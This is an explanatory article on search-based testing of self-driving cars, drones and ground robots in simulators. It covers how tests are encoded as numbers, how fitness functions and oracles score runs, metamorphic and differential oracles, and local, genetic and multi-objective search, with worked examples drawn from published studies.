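# Search-based testing of self-driving cars, drones and robots: methods, applications and open problems

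## How search finds failures in autonomous systems

Search-based testing treats finding software failures as an optimisation problem. An algorithm proposes a test, a computer runs it, a formula scores how close the software came to failing, and the algorithm uses that score to choose the next test. Researchers and engineers apply the method to self-driving cars, drones, ground robots and industrial controllers. They nearly always run the tests in a simulator because they are looking for tests that end in a crash.

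A small example illustrates most of the method. A drone must fly without a pilot to a point about 50 metres away, then return and land. A box the size of a small building stands on the direct route, and the drone avoids it easily. The task is to find where a second box would make the drone pass dangerously close to one of the two.

Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella (2023) presented a search tool, now known as Surrealist, in *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. The system under test (the software being searched for failures) was PX4, a widely used open-source drone autopilot, running with its obstacle-avoidance module. The details below come from a technical report on the same work, *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for UAVs* (2023).

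### The search loop

The search begins with a seed test, an ordinary test case that it then alters. In the seed, the second box stands 15 m to the right of the first, too far away to matter, and the drone stays 3.36 m clear of both. The second box's size and angle are fixed, so the search can change only its position.

The algorithm proposes moving the box 4 m in either direction along one axis of the map. A simulator flies the mission ten times for each new position, because flights vary slightly even with the same set-up. A fitness function computes a single number from each flight's log, giving most weight to the shortest distance between drone and box. Each position takes the score of its most dangerous flight. If the better of the two positions beats the best one so far, the algorithm starts its next pair of proposals from there. It halves the step if both are worse and doubles it after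 several successes in a row in one direction. It then does the same along the other axis, and keeps alternating between the two until no move helps or it reaches the simulation limit, here 50 placements.

The team repeated the search ten times, and the clearance fell to zero every time, after an average of about 37 placements. With the box where the search had left it, the drone crashed in 25% of flights and came within 1.5 m of a box in 84%, including the crashes. When the boxes were even slightly closer together, the drone always flew safely around the left of the first one, so a tester who assumed that a tighter gap was a harder test would have missed the failure.

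Shrinah and Eder (2025), in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, draw on their own tests of the same avoidance software to offer an explanation for why two boxes can defeat an autopilot that copes with one. Its planner is biased towards headings that point to the goal, so the drone stays close to the end of the first box and then turns back towards its route. A second box in the right place stops it from swinging wide, and the drone has to follow an S-shaped path close to the obstacles.

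Testers still have to decide what counts as a failure. *A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2024) defines a simulation test by its subject, environment, task and oracle, which is the rule that decides whether the test passes or fails. An oracle is easy to write for a function that adds two numbers, but harder for a drone because no single flight path is correct. Drone testers therefore use a threshold and call a test critical when the drone comes within 1.5 m of an obstacle. They also need to exclude trivial failures, so *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024), the report on the first contest for drone-test generators, treats a test as invalid if its obstacles wall off the route.

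### Why testers cannot try everything

A tester with enough computers might hope to skip the search and run every arrangement of boxes. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, describe each of two boxes by five numbers for its size, position and rotation, which makes ten numbers per test. Allow each number only ten values, and assume three minutes per run:

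10¹⁰ tests × 3 minutes = 5 × 10⁸ hours ≈ 57,000 years

Three minutes is a realistic estimate, since Shrinah and Eder put one simulated flight at several minutes. Using a thousand machines would cut the total to 57 years, for one route and one version of the autopilot. The grid would still be coarse. The drone contest allows boxes in an area 70 m long, so ten positions along it would be more than 7 m apart, and a grid that coarse can miss a failure that disappears when a box moves slightly.

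Road scenes can vary in too many ways to test every combination. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, described driving scenarios using 32 attributes, including road type, vehicle speed and weather. With just two values for each attribute, there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations, before physics and traffic rules exclude some of them. Their experiments took around 350 hours for a little over 700 scenarios, or about half an hour each. At that rate, the full set would take about 245,000 years.

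Search uses its few runs where the score is improving and does not try to cover the whole space, which it could do no better than brute force. This works only if the score improves gradually as tests approach a failure. In the drone case it does, because box positions that slightly reduce the drone's clearance are usually near positions that reduce it a lot. If a fault occurs only at one exact position, and clearance does not fall as tests approach it, the search has nothing to guide it and will do no better than random testing.

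### What happens inside the simulator

Ul Haq and colleagues describe a driving simulator as containing moving models of vehicles, with their sensors, cameras and actuators, as well as models of people, roads, buildings and weather. The software under test can be the real code rather than a model. In the drone case, PX4's own code receives sensor readings from the simulated world and sends motor commands back, which engineers call software-in-the-loop simulation. They can also use hardware-in-the-loop simulation, where the code runs on a real flight-controller board that receives simulated inputs.

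A test bench automates the work around each test run. Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella (2024), in *Simulation-based Testing of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles with Aerialist*, built one that sets up the boxes, starts the autopilot, uploads the mission, monitors the flight and saves the log. It also runs many flights in parallel. The ten repeated searches required 5,000 simulated flights, which took about two days on the team's small cluster. The team estimated that a single machine would need at least 20 days.

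Such a run forms a closed loop, in which what the system does changes what it senses next. PX4's planner recalculates the path every 100 milliseconds from what the drone's camera can see. As the drone moves, the camera's view of the boxes changes, and the next plan starts from the new view. A slight swerve early on can therefore decide which side of a box the drone ends up on.

Autonomous systems can be tested one module at a time or as a whole. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*, divide a typical driving system into modules for sensing, perception, planning and control, and note that some designs replace the last three with one end-to-end network. A module-level test checks one part alone, for instance by running a network on recorded images and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. A system-level test runs the parts together and checks,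 for example, whether the car stayed in its lane. The choice of level gets little attention in robotics. Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026), in *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, reviewed 247 papers on robot testing and counted 26 that dealt with test levels, 43 with simulation-based testing and 13 with tests in the real world.

Testing a module on recorded data takes far fewer resources than testing it in a simulator, so it matters whether the two methods catch the same failures. Ul Haq and colleagues used both methods to test three networks that steer a car from camera images. In the offline tests, they measured the average gap between the network's steering angle and the correct one. In the online tests, the network drove a simulated car, and a drift of 1.5 m from the lane centre counted as a violation. Large offline errors always went with severe violations in the simulator, but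 many violations occurred without large offline errors because small errors had added up. On recorded images, a slightly wrong angle doesn't affect the next image, which comes from wherever the recording car was. In the simulator, the car drifts a little, and the network must steer from there. The team then tried to learn the conditions under which offline testing would be enough, but found none that predicted agreement between the two methods with a probability above 71%.

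Those networks are old, and scoring on recorded data has improved since. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published open-loop and closed-loop results for newer driving systems. The traditional open-loop measure is the distance between the path a system predicts and the path the human driver took. Across seven systems, its rank correlation with closed-loop driving scores was −0.36, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A newer open-loop score that checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress had a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. Eight systems is a small sample, and the two rankings still differed in places. One very cautious system came third on recorded data and fifth in closed loop, where it lost points for driving too slowly.

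The remaining gap comes from how the tests are structured. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that open-loop tests score a system in situations an expert driver encountered, while closed-loop tests score it in situations its own driving leads to. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop tests cannot measure recovery from a mistake. Closed-loop tests are therefore the right choice for finding crashes, whatever resources they require.

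### Search compared with other ways of testing

According to Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, drone engineers usually write tests by hand and fly them in the field. In their 2023 paper, they imagine a customer who has watched a drone fly safely around one building and wonders what would happen if the building were a different size or the weather changed. A hand-written test checks the case its author thought of, and engineers can rerun it after every software update. But it doesn't cover cases nobody anticipated, and the narrow trap between the two boxes is hard to anticipate.

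Road tests use real sensors in real traffic and include situations that no one modelled. They also measure the actual failure rate, but slowly. If an acceptable system has, for example, one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before its operator could say with 95% confidence that the system is at least that good. A substantial change to the software weakens that evidence. Ul Haq and colleagues also point out that road data is expensive to collect and lacks variety. The public driving recordings they used contained only sunny weather.

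Random sampling in a simulator is the fairest baseline for search, because it uses the same tools without feedback from earlier results. Shrinah and colleagues generated 2,716 random two-box tests, of which 265 (about 10%) were critical. They then trained a neural network on those results to predict clearance, and used it to choose which new candidates to simulate. Of the 900 tests chosen this way, 375 (about 42%) were critical. That percentage excludes the random tests used for training; over all 3,616 runs, the rate is about 18%. However, the random generator already had expert knowledge built into it, and the team expects sampling without that knowledge to do far worse than 10%.

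Guided search becomes more useful as failures get rarer. If one test in 100,000 fails, random sampling needs 100,000 runs on average to find a failure, which takes about seven months on one machine at three minutes per run. However, random sampling can also estimate the failure rate in real use. If the tester draws scenarios in the proportions in which they occur in use, the share that fail approximates that rate, as far as the simulator is accurate. A guided search can't give this estimate because it deliberately favours scenarios that are likely to fail. In the drone case, 84% of flights through one carefully chosen arrangement of boxes were unsafe, but that figure doesn't show how often a real drone will meet a similar arrangement.

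Formal proof can cover every input, which no amount of testing can do, but only for a mathematical model of the system. To prove that the drone never comes within 1.5 m of a box, an engineer would need equations for what the camera captures at every distance and in every light, and for how the airframe responds. If those equations are wrong, the proof does not carry over to the machine. Search needs only a system that runs and a way to score each run afterwards. However, a search that finds no failure proves very little, only that one algorithm, with one budget and one description of the world, found none.

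### Where the method came from

Search was first used to test ordinary programs. In 1976 Webb Miller and David Spooner published a method for generating floating-point test data by numerical optimisation. For example, a program might have a branch that runs only when an input *x* equals 4,217. Random 32-bit integers will reach that branch about once in four billion tries. A search that scores each try by the distance |*x* − 4,217|, and keeps whatever lowers the score, gets there in dozens of steps. The drone loop works the same way, except that it searches for a crash instead of a line of code.

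In 1992, S. Xanthakis and colleagues tested software using genetic algorithms, which create new candidates from the best earlier ones. Mark Harman and Bryan Jones named the wider field search-based software engineering in 2001. Testing has remained one of its main uses, since a test generator needs little more than inputs to vary and a result to score.

In the 2010s researchers applied the approach to vehicles and controllers. Raja Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used evolutionary search on vision-based control systems for cars in 2018, and Alessio Gambi and colleagues generated virtual roads for self-driving cars in 2019. Control engineers worked on a related method, falsification, which searches for an input that breaks a formally stated requirement. Searches on vehicles get far fewer tries than searches on software. Calling a function takes a fraction of a second, so a search over program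 inputs can make an enormous number of tries, while a search over flights may get 50 or 200. Work on drones came later. The first contest for drone-test generators took place in 2024, and ICST's *UAV Testing Competition* still set the same obstacle-placing task in 2026. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) adapts Surrealist to a four-legged robot.

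## Describing a test in numbers and scoring how close it comes to failure

A search algorithm can only alter numbers, so before it can look for a dangerous road or arrangement of boxes, testers have to encode the scene as a list of numbers. This encoding determines which failures the search can find. A fitness function scores how close each test comes to failure, and the search uses these scores to choose which tests to try next.

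### Four encodings

Testers describe the system's surroundings and let the simulator compute what the sensors pick up. It would be more direct to vary the system's own inputs, such as camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. But Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2023) point out in *AmbieGen* that valid combinations of these readings would be hard to generate, since the camera and the lidar have to show the same scene.

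**Roads.** A road can be a handful of control points with a smooth curve through them. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) uses nine points and a Catmull–Rom spline, a curve made of short pieces. Each piece depends on four neighbouring points and runs between the middle two, so the road passes through seven of the nine points and the outer two only shape its ends. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) stores the same kind of road as directions and lengths. One road with five segments reads:

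(−90, −110, 173, −120, −140, 10, 20, 18, 17, 15)

A road with five segments can be described by ten numbers. The first five are the angles of the segments in degrees, and the last five are their lengths. Adding 10 to the fifth number turns the last segment by ten degrees. Swapping the tails of two such roads makes two new ones.

Another option is the cubic Bézier curve, which *Automatic Map Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2022) uses for lanes. It computes every point of the lane from four control points:

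B(t) = (1 − t)³P₀ + 3(1 − t)²t P₁ + 3(1 − t)t² P₂ + t³P₃, with t running from 0 to 1

The lane starts at P₀ and ends at P₃, while P₁ and P₂ set its direction at each end. All four points affect the lane everywhere between its ends, so moving any one of them shifts the whole lane. Klück, Klampfl and Wotawa (2021), in *Automatic Generation of Challenging Road Networks for ALKS Testing*, note the same effect in their Bézier roads. With a Catmull–Rom spline, moving a point changes at most four neighbouring pieces. If a car has nearly left the road at one bend, a search using the spline can sharpen that bend and leave most of the road unchanged. With a single Bézier curve, the same edit also changes the rest of the road, and the near miss may disappear.

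*Fitness Functions for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* (Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller, 2019) describes a motorway scene in ten numbers. The car under test catches up with a slower car and moves to the middle lane, just as another car moves into that lane behind it. Each of the three other cars has a starting position (0 to 300 m), a start time (0 to 3 seconds) and a target speed (80 to 140 km/h). The tenth number is when one of them changes lanes. None of the numbers describes the car under test, because the purpose of the run is to find out what that car does.

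Shrinah and colleagues use ten numbers to describe two box-shaped obstacles in a drone test, for example (10, 5, 20, 15, 30, 8, 4, 38, 25, 0). The first five describe a 10 × 5 m box centred 20 m along the test area and 15 m across it, rotated by 30 degrees. The other five describe an 8 × 4 m box centred at 38 m and 25 m, with no rotation. In *A search-based framework for automatic generation of testing environments for cyber–physical systems*, Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) divide a ground robot's 50 × 50 m room into 50 strips and put one wall in each. Three numbers give each wall's orientation, length and position, so describing the room takes 150 numbers.

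**Input signals.** For some controllers, a test is only an input that changes over time, such as the target temperature of a heater. The simplest encoding lists the value at fixed times. With one value every four hours, a day's schedule might be (17, 17, 21, 19, 21, 17) in degrees Celsius. A rule fills the gaps by holding each value until the next one or drawing a line between them. In their test of a wireless thermostat, Humeniuk and colleagues also let the times vary. Each entry has a target from 16 to 25 °C, a duration from one to four hours, and one of seven patterns of heating and cooling measured in a real room.

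### What an encoding leaves out

A search can find only the failures that its encoding can express. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023) reports on a contest for road-generating tools in which every test took place on a flat two-lane road surrounded by grass on a sunny day. No entrant, however many simulations it ran, could have found out whether the car under test would leave its lane in fog, on a hill or beside a lorry. In *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics*, Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) studied a collection of more than 32,000 tests made with tools from this series of contests. The rules required one continuous road that never crosses itself, so the collection contains no junctions or roundabouts, although these could well make the driving harder.

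The limits on each number exclude failures too. In the motorway scene the other cars aim for at least 80 km/h, so the search will never try a lorry cruising at 60 km/h. Other gaps come from the structure of the list. Humeniuk and colleagues criticise an early encoding for tests of emergency braking because it gives the weather and the road one value each for the whole test. That encoding cannot describe a road whose surface changes halfway along.

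Every number added to the encoding enlarges the space to search. Hauer and colleagues argue that a space containing all possible traffic would be too complex for current search methods, so they prefer one small encoding per type of situation, such as a lane change or a car cutting in. Engineers then also learn which types of situation the system handles badly, which Hauer and colleagues expect certification authorities to ask for. However, people have to think of the types first, and the search only explores variations within them.

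Two encodings that cover similar roads can still lead a search to different roads, because they differ in which roads count as neighbours. *Analysis of Road Representations in Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) compared six ways of encoding a road on the same lane-keeping task, by the failures they triggered and the variety of roads they produced. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024) report in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* that the 2021 study concluded that the road's curvature and orientation most influence how the car behaves.

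### Dealing with invalid tests

Most encodings can also express tests that make no sense. Ten random numbers may put one box inside the other, and random control points may produce a road that crosses itself. *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* (Blattner, Kehrer and colleagues, 2024) reports that only about half the roads from Frenetic, one of the most successful road generators, were valid.

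Rejecting invalid tests before the simulator starts takes almost no computing time. The tool in *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (2022) computes sample points along each candidate road, and the simulator builds the road only if those points are valid. Blattner and colleagues delete any road that crosses itself, leaves the 200 × 200 m map or bends too sharply. Avoiding invalid tests altogether is better still. Shrinah and colleagues do this by drawing random numbers under constraints that keep the boxes apart and inside the permitted area.

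Repair changes a promising but slightly invalid test so that the search can still use it. *AdaFrenetic at the SBST 2022 Tool Competition* (2022) presents a version of Frenetic that adjusts the road points to reduce the number of invalid roads. With any repair, however, the simulator runs a different test from the one the algorithm proposed, and several proposals may become the same road.

A penalty leaves the invalid test in the search but gives it a bad score. Humeniuk and colleagues give invalid roads a score of 0 in a search that looks for high scores. This keeps them out of the results, but a road that barely touches itself scores the same as one that crosses itself many times, so the score doesn't show which one is nearly usable. A graded penalty avoids this problem. For example, if the penalty for overlapping boxes is the area of the overlap, a layout with 2 m² of overlap scores better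 than one with 12 m².

The rules involve judgement. Blattner and colleagues know of no agreed definition of an overly sharp turn. Their highest-scoring roads had jagged segments, so they added a step to smooth them. A search will move towards roads that the rules only just allow, and even a good driver might leave the lane on such a road.

### Three common scores

The simplest score is the minimum distance:

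D = min over t of d(t)

Here d(t) is the distance between the system and the nearest obstacle at time t. The goal of a search is to make this score small, and the drone search in the previous section relied mainly on it.

Distance ignores speed, so tests with other traffic often use time to collision, which Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues define as the estimated time until the car would hit an obstacle if it kept its current speed and path. For one car following another in the same lane:

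TTC(t) = d(t) / (v_rear − v_front)

If a car driving at 25 m/s is 20 m behind a car driving at 15 m/s, the time to collision is 20 / (25 − 15) = 2 seconds. If both cars drive at 25 m/s, the gap never closes and the formula gives no finite value. The score for the run is the smallest time to collision reached.

For lane keeping, the usual score is the largest distance from the lane centre:

L = max over t of |e(t)|

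The term e(t) is the sideways distance between the car and the centre line of its lane. Here a larger value is worse, so the search tries to raise it.

A fixed distance means different things at different speeds. Hauer and colleagues therefore subtract the distance that the car ought to keep at that moment:

B = min over t of [d(t) − safe(t)]

Suppose, as a simple rule, that a car should stay two seconds behind the one in front. At 120 km/h that means about 67 m, so a gap of 40 m gives a buffer of −27 m. At 30 km/h it means about 17 m, so a gap of 20 m gives +3 m. Minimum distance would rank the slow case as the more dangerous of the two, which is wrong. The buffer ranks them correctly, and its sign shows whether the car broke the rule. (Control engineers derive a similar margin, called robustness, from requirements written in formal logic.)

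### The score and the verdict

The fitness function measures how close a test comes to failure, while the oracle determines whether the test failed. When a search simulates a layout of boxes for the drone, the fitness is the smallest clearance, and the oracle compares that clearance with the 1.5 m threshold.

| Layout | Fitness (smallest clearance) | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 m | not critical |
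| B | 1.4 m | critical |
| C | 0.2 m | critical |

The tester keeps both B and C as findings, but the search continues from C. If moving one of C's boxes one way gives a clearance of 0.6 m and moving it the other way gives 0.1 m, the search continues from the layout with 0.1 m.

If the algorithm received only the oracle's verdict, it could not rank C above B. Layout A would tie with a layout that left 1.6 m, although the second is only 10 cm from being critical. Coarse bands, like those the drone contest uses to award points for clearance, also produce ties.

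The fitness function and the oracle can measure different things. When Humeniuk and colleagues tested the ground robot, their fitness was the length of the shortest route through the room, which a planning program can compute from the map without running the robot. The oracle checked whether the simulated robot hit a wall or failed to reach its goal. A long route usually has many turns, which give the robot more chances to fail. A random room had a route of about 79 m, and one from the search had a route of about 202 m. In their later paper, Humeniuk and colleagues report that the search found nine failures on average in two hours, compared with two for random generation. A rough stand-in for failure can therefore guide a search well, provided that a separate oracle checks the results.

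The oracle needs care as well. A collision that no driver could have avoided, for example, is a poor reason to fail the car.

### How scores mislead the search

The most basic problem is a score that stays the same when the test changes. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) measured how scores vary across tests of whole software systems. It found that similar tests mostly got the same score, which held the search back.

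In driving tests, flat regions often appear because the interesting event never happens. In the motorway scene, the safety buffer during a lane change has no value if the car under test stays in its lane. Hauer and colleagues warn that if all such runs get the same bad score, the algorithm does no better than random selection, so they measure how far each run is from producing the event. Suppose the car should be between two others when it changes lanes, and those two are at 100 m and 140 m along the road. The score is the car's distance from the middle of the gap, at 120 m, so a run with the car at 90 m scores 30 and one with it at 95 m scores 25. The search favours the lower score and so moves towards the gap, even though neither run has reached it.

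They then stack such scores in stages. If the car changes lanes ahead of a vehicle it should have followed, the run gets a large constant plus the car's lead in metres. If the order is right but the two lane changes do not coincide, the run gets a smaller constant plus the mismatch in seconds. The score becomes the safety buffer only when the run meets all the conditions. Because the constants shrink from stage to stage, any run at a later stage gets a lower, and therefore better, score than any run at an earlier one. The team wrote scores of this kind for all 24 types of motorway crash and near-crash from an earlier analysis of recorded driving.

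Minimum distance also has a flat region, because every crash scores zero, whether it is a scrape or a high-speed impact. A tester who wants the search to distinguish between them has to add another measure, such as the speed at contact.

A score can also vary smoothly and still lead the search towards normal driving. Blattner and colleagues make this objection to using distance from the lane centre as a score. Good drivers move to the outside before a bend to widen the curve and reduce the sideways force, so the score rises even though nothing is wrong.

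They replaced the formula with a neural network trained on 12,561 short stretches of road from earlier simulations. The network estimated the chance of leaving the lane at each point, and the fitness of a road was the sum of these estimates. About 64% of the resulting tests made the car leave its lane. But the network had caught only about half of the points where cars left the lane in its validation data, and it needed many known failures to learn from. Only about 300 of the 1,174 generated roads differed from every training road by more than the team's threshold for duplicates, so a learned score of this kind may mostly lead the search back to failures that testers already know.

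Adding the margins for several requirements into one score can also mislead the search. Suppose the car comes within 0.1 m of the lane edge and 9 m of the nearest vehicle in one test, while the same margins are 2 m and 4 m in another. The sums are 9.1 and 6, so a search that minimizes the sum ranks the second test as closer to failure, even though the first is only 0.1 m from failure.

Adding quantities in different units is even riskier. DriveFuzz, a tool for testing self-driving software, combines the number of hard brakings, hard accelerations, sharp turns and two kinds of steering error with 1/md, where md is the minimum distance in metres. When the car's closest approach shrinks from 5 m to 1 m, 1/md rises by 0.8, from 0.2 to 1. This counts for less than one extra hard braking, which is probably unintentional. Testers can avoid the problem by keeping the scores separate and using an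 algorithm that handles several at once.

Scoring a run only by its worst moment also discards information. *SimADFuzz* (Yang, Zhou and Chen, 2024) gives the example of a car that brakes twice at a T-junction, first 5 m from a vehicle turning left and then 7 m from one turning right. The minimum distance is 5 m with or without the second encounter. But a small change to the scene might have turned either encounter into a crash, so a run with both is a better starting point than a run with one. SimADFuzz instead scores runs with a network trained to predict violations from the sequence of positions and speeds. It found 27 more violations than DriveFuzz, but it also alters scenes differently, so the gain cannot be attributed to the new score alone.

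Some failures don't involve coming close to an obstacle. The ground robot sometimes got stuck and never reached its goal, without touching anything. Shrinah and colleagues simulated 900 flights in layouts chosen by their trained model, and 73 ran past the 500-second limit before the drone finished its mission. A drone that hovers at a safe distance until time runs out keeps a large clearance, so a search for small clearances will avoid such layouts. Yousefizadeh and colleagues give a similar example of a car that brakes hard when the vehicle ahead is still far away. Neither distance nor time to collision would show a problem, but the driver behind might run into the braking car.

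### Oracles that compare runs

Needless braking is hard to define with a formula, because the right speed depends on the road, the weather and everyone nearby. Testers can more easily state how two related runs should compare. This statement, called a metamorphic relation, describes a change to the test and how the behaviour should change in response.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues use the example of a car approaching a pedestrian on a clear day. Adding fog should make the car slow down. Suppose it passes the pedestrian at 8 m/s in clear weather and at 9 m/s in fog. A tester can tell that something is wrong without knowing the correct speed. The size of the violation, here 1 m/s, can also serve as the fitness. If moving the pedestrian gives 8 m/s in clear weather and 11 m/s in fog, the violation grows to 3 m/s, and the search continues from that new position.

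The car may reach the pedestrian at different times in two runs, so Yousefizadeh and colleagues align the recordings with dynamic time warping, which stretches or squeezes them until matching moments line up. They then compare the speeds only during the part of the run where the relation should hold, since a car has no reason to slow down for a pedestrian who is still far away. They used this method to test Interfuser, a neural driving system, in the CARLA driving simulator. Their search found more severe and more varied violations than the baseline methods, and experts judged most of the violations they assessed to be real safety risks.

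Other relations require the behaviour to stay the same. In an earlier study described by Yousefizadeh and colleagues, Zhou and Sun added a few random laser points outside the area that a car's perception software was meant to examine. The points should have made no difference, but the software sometimes missed obstacles close to the car. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (Adigun and Eisele, 2022) presents one relation for a single drone avoiding obstacles and another for several drones. These exposed weaknesses in both the avoidance algorithm and its implementation.

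The method depends on the relation being true. Shrinah and colleagues caution that a drone's response may depend on its speed, its heading and the earlier parts of the mission as well as the layout. A change in clearance when a tester rotates the whole layout together with the flight path therefore need not be a fault. The relation also has to tolerate the usual variation between simulated flights, and each test needs two simulations where an ordinary score needs one. The method can also miss faults, because a car that drives much too fast in clear weather and only slightly slower in fog still satisfies a relation that requires it to slow down in fog.

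A differential oracle compares two versions of the system in the same test, which is useful after a software update. But a difference alone shows only that the behaviour has changed, and the new behaviour may be better. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) therefore checks both versions against a metamorphic relation and scores the test by the difference in how badly they violate it.

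In the fog example, suppose both versions pass the pedestrian at 8 m/s in clear weather. In fog, the old version slows to 7 m/s and the new one speeds up to 9 m/s. The violations are 0 and 1 m/s, so the score is 1 and the update has made the car worse. If both versions speed up to 9 m/s, the violations are equal and the score is 0, so the search misses a fault that the fog relation alone would have revealed.

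## Choosing the search algorithm

Once testers can write a test as a list of numbers and score each run, they need an algorithm to pick the next numbers to try. The choice depends on how many tests they can run, how many requirements they want to break, how varied the failures should be, and whether other actors must react during the run. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for testing end-to-end driving systems with 21 practitioners at a car manufacturer. Of the 16 methods for generating dangerous scenarios, eight used constraints or search, four used reinforcement learning, two used generative models and two used adversarial perturbation, which makes small harmful changes to the system's inputs.

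### Random and constrained-random sampling

The simplest method draws each number in a test at random from its permitted range, discards invalid tests and runs the rest. No run depends on an earlier one, so testers can spread the work over any number of machines. Latin hypercube sampling covers the ranges more evenly. For 40 tests, it divides each number's range into 40 slices and uses every slice once.

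Constrained-random sampling uses knowledge about which tests are worth running to guide random choices. Humeniuk and colleagues use it to create the first roads in AmbieGen, their search tool. A road with only straight segments hardly ever makes a car leave its lane, so they choose segments with a Markov chain, a table that gives the probability of each type of segment after the current one. For example, if a straight segment follows another with probability 0.2, a straight segment is followed by five more once in 3,125 tries, compared with once in 243 if straight, left and right segments are equally likely.

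Random sampling doesn't use earlier results to choose new tests, so it keeps trying safe regions as often as dangerous ones. Constraints help only if the expert who chose them is right. Limiting the drone tests to the tightest gaps, for example, would have missed the failure described earlier.

### Local search and genetic algorithms

Local search starts from one test, tries small changes and keeps those that improve the score. The drone search that moved one box at a time is an example. Local search needs only dozens of runs, so it suits slow simulators, as long as the tester has a reasonable seed test.

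Greedy search fails when it reaches a test that scores better than all its neighbours but is not the best overall. If a drone clears a box by 2 m, and moving the box slightly in any direction gives the drone more room, the search stops there, even if moving the box 10 m would cause a crash. The usual remedy is to start again from a different test. The greedy search that *TESTNAV* (2026) uses as a baseline starts from a random test, moves repeatedly to the best-scoring neighbour, and restarts when no neighbour is better.

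Genetic algorithms work on a whole population of tests, so they explore several regions at once. AmbieGen's version has these steps:

1. Generate a population of tests and score each one.
2. Draw two tests at random and keep the better one as a parent. Repeat until there are enough parents.
3. Cut two parents at the same point in their lists and swap the tails, which makes two new tests. This is crossover.
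4. Mutate some of the new tests by changing a value, exchanging two elements or shuffling several.
5. Score the new tests, merge them with the old population and keep the best. Return to step 2.

Crossover is useful when parts of a test are difficult independently of each other. If one road has a hard bend near its start and another has one near its end, crossover can produce a road with both. But if the difficulty comes from how a road's two halves fit together, crossover usually destroys it.

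The main drawback of evolutionary search is the number of runs it needs. For the ground robot, AmbieGen scored 20,000 rooms in each search. Simulating all of them at three minutes each would have taken 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The search took about 45 minutes because the tool scored rooms with a route planner and simulated only the final ones. A population can also fill up with near-copies of one good test, after which crossover produces nothing new.

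Long lists of numbers also slow the search, because many mutations change something that barely matters. EpiTESTER, one of the methods in the review by Song and colleagues, uses a neural network to estimate which features of the scene have the most influence. Its genetic algorithm then temporarily switches off the others.

### Searching for danger and variety with NSGA-II

A search for the smallest clearance may return many versions of the same crash. Testers can add a second objective, such as low similarity to earlier tests. NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm, keeps the two scores separate and compares tests on each.

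One test dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, four drone tests could be compared on two objectives: clearance in metres and similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Lower is better for both.

| Test | Clearance | Similarity to earlier tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| C | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| D | 1.4 | 0.1 |

B dominates C because it has less clearance and is less similar to earlier tests. Nothing dominates A, which has the smallest clearance, or D, which is the least similar. Nothing dominates B either, since A is more similar and D has more clearance. A, B and D therefore form the Pareto front. If the next generation has room for three tests, NSGA-II keeps these and drops C.

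If there is room for only two, it uses crowding distance, which measures how isolated a test is on the front. The tests at the two ends, A and D, get an infinite value so that the search keeps the extremes. For B, the algorithm takes the gap between its neighbours on each objective, divides it by the front's full range and adds the results:

(1.4 − 0.4) / 1.0 + (0.9 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 2

B has the lowest value and drops out. On a longer front, the same rule removes tests from crowded stretches and keeps isolated ones.

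This selection can keep a harmless test because it is unusual. For example, a flight with 6 m of clearance and a similarity of 0.05 would join the front because no other test is as novel. AmbieGen therefore requires a minimum level of danger.

Humeniuk and colleagues compared random search, a genetic algorithm that optimized only danger, and NSGA-II, which optimized both danger and diversity. They gave each method the same number of evaluations on a simplified model of the system and repeated every search 30 times. The table gives the average of the best danger scores, where higher is more dangerous.

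| System and score | Evaluations | Random | Single-objective | Multi-objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, temperature error (°C) | 50,000 | 1.6 | about 3 | about 3 |
| Ground robot, route length (m) | 20,000 | 159 | 278 | 252 |
| Car, distance from lane centre | 100,000 | 9 | 16 | 17 |

Adding diversity made the best test less dangerous only in the robot case, by about 10%. In all three cases, the multi-objective search produced more varied tests than the single-objective one, so the team recommends it.

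The team then gave the multi-objective version of AmbieGen and random search two hours each to find failures in full simulators. In the robot test, AmbieGen found nine failures and random search found two, as mentioned earlier. In the car test, AmbieGen found 14 on average and random search found eight, though Humeniuk and colleagues later reported the random search figure as nine.

The result for the car is weaker than it looks, because AmbieGen's advantage came from producing good candidates faster, and its individual roads were no more likely to cause a failure. In the two hours, AmbieGen ran about 138 valid roads and random search only 65, and about 10% and 12% of them, respectively, caused failures. The "random" method scored some 5,000 roads on the simplified model and simulated only the best one, while AmbieGen got about seven roads from the same effort.

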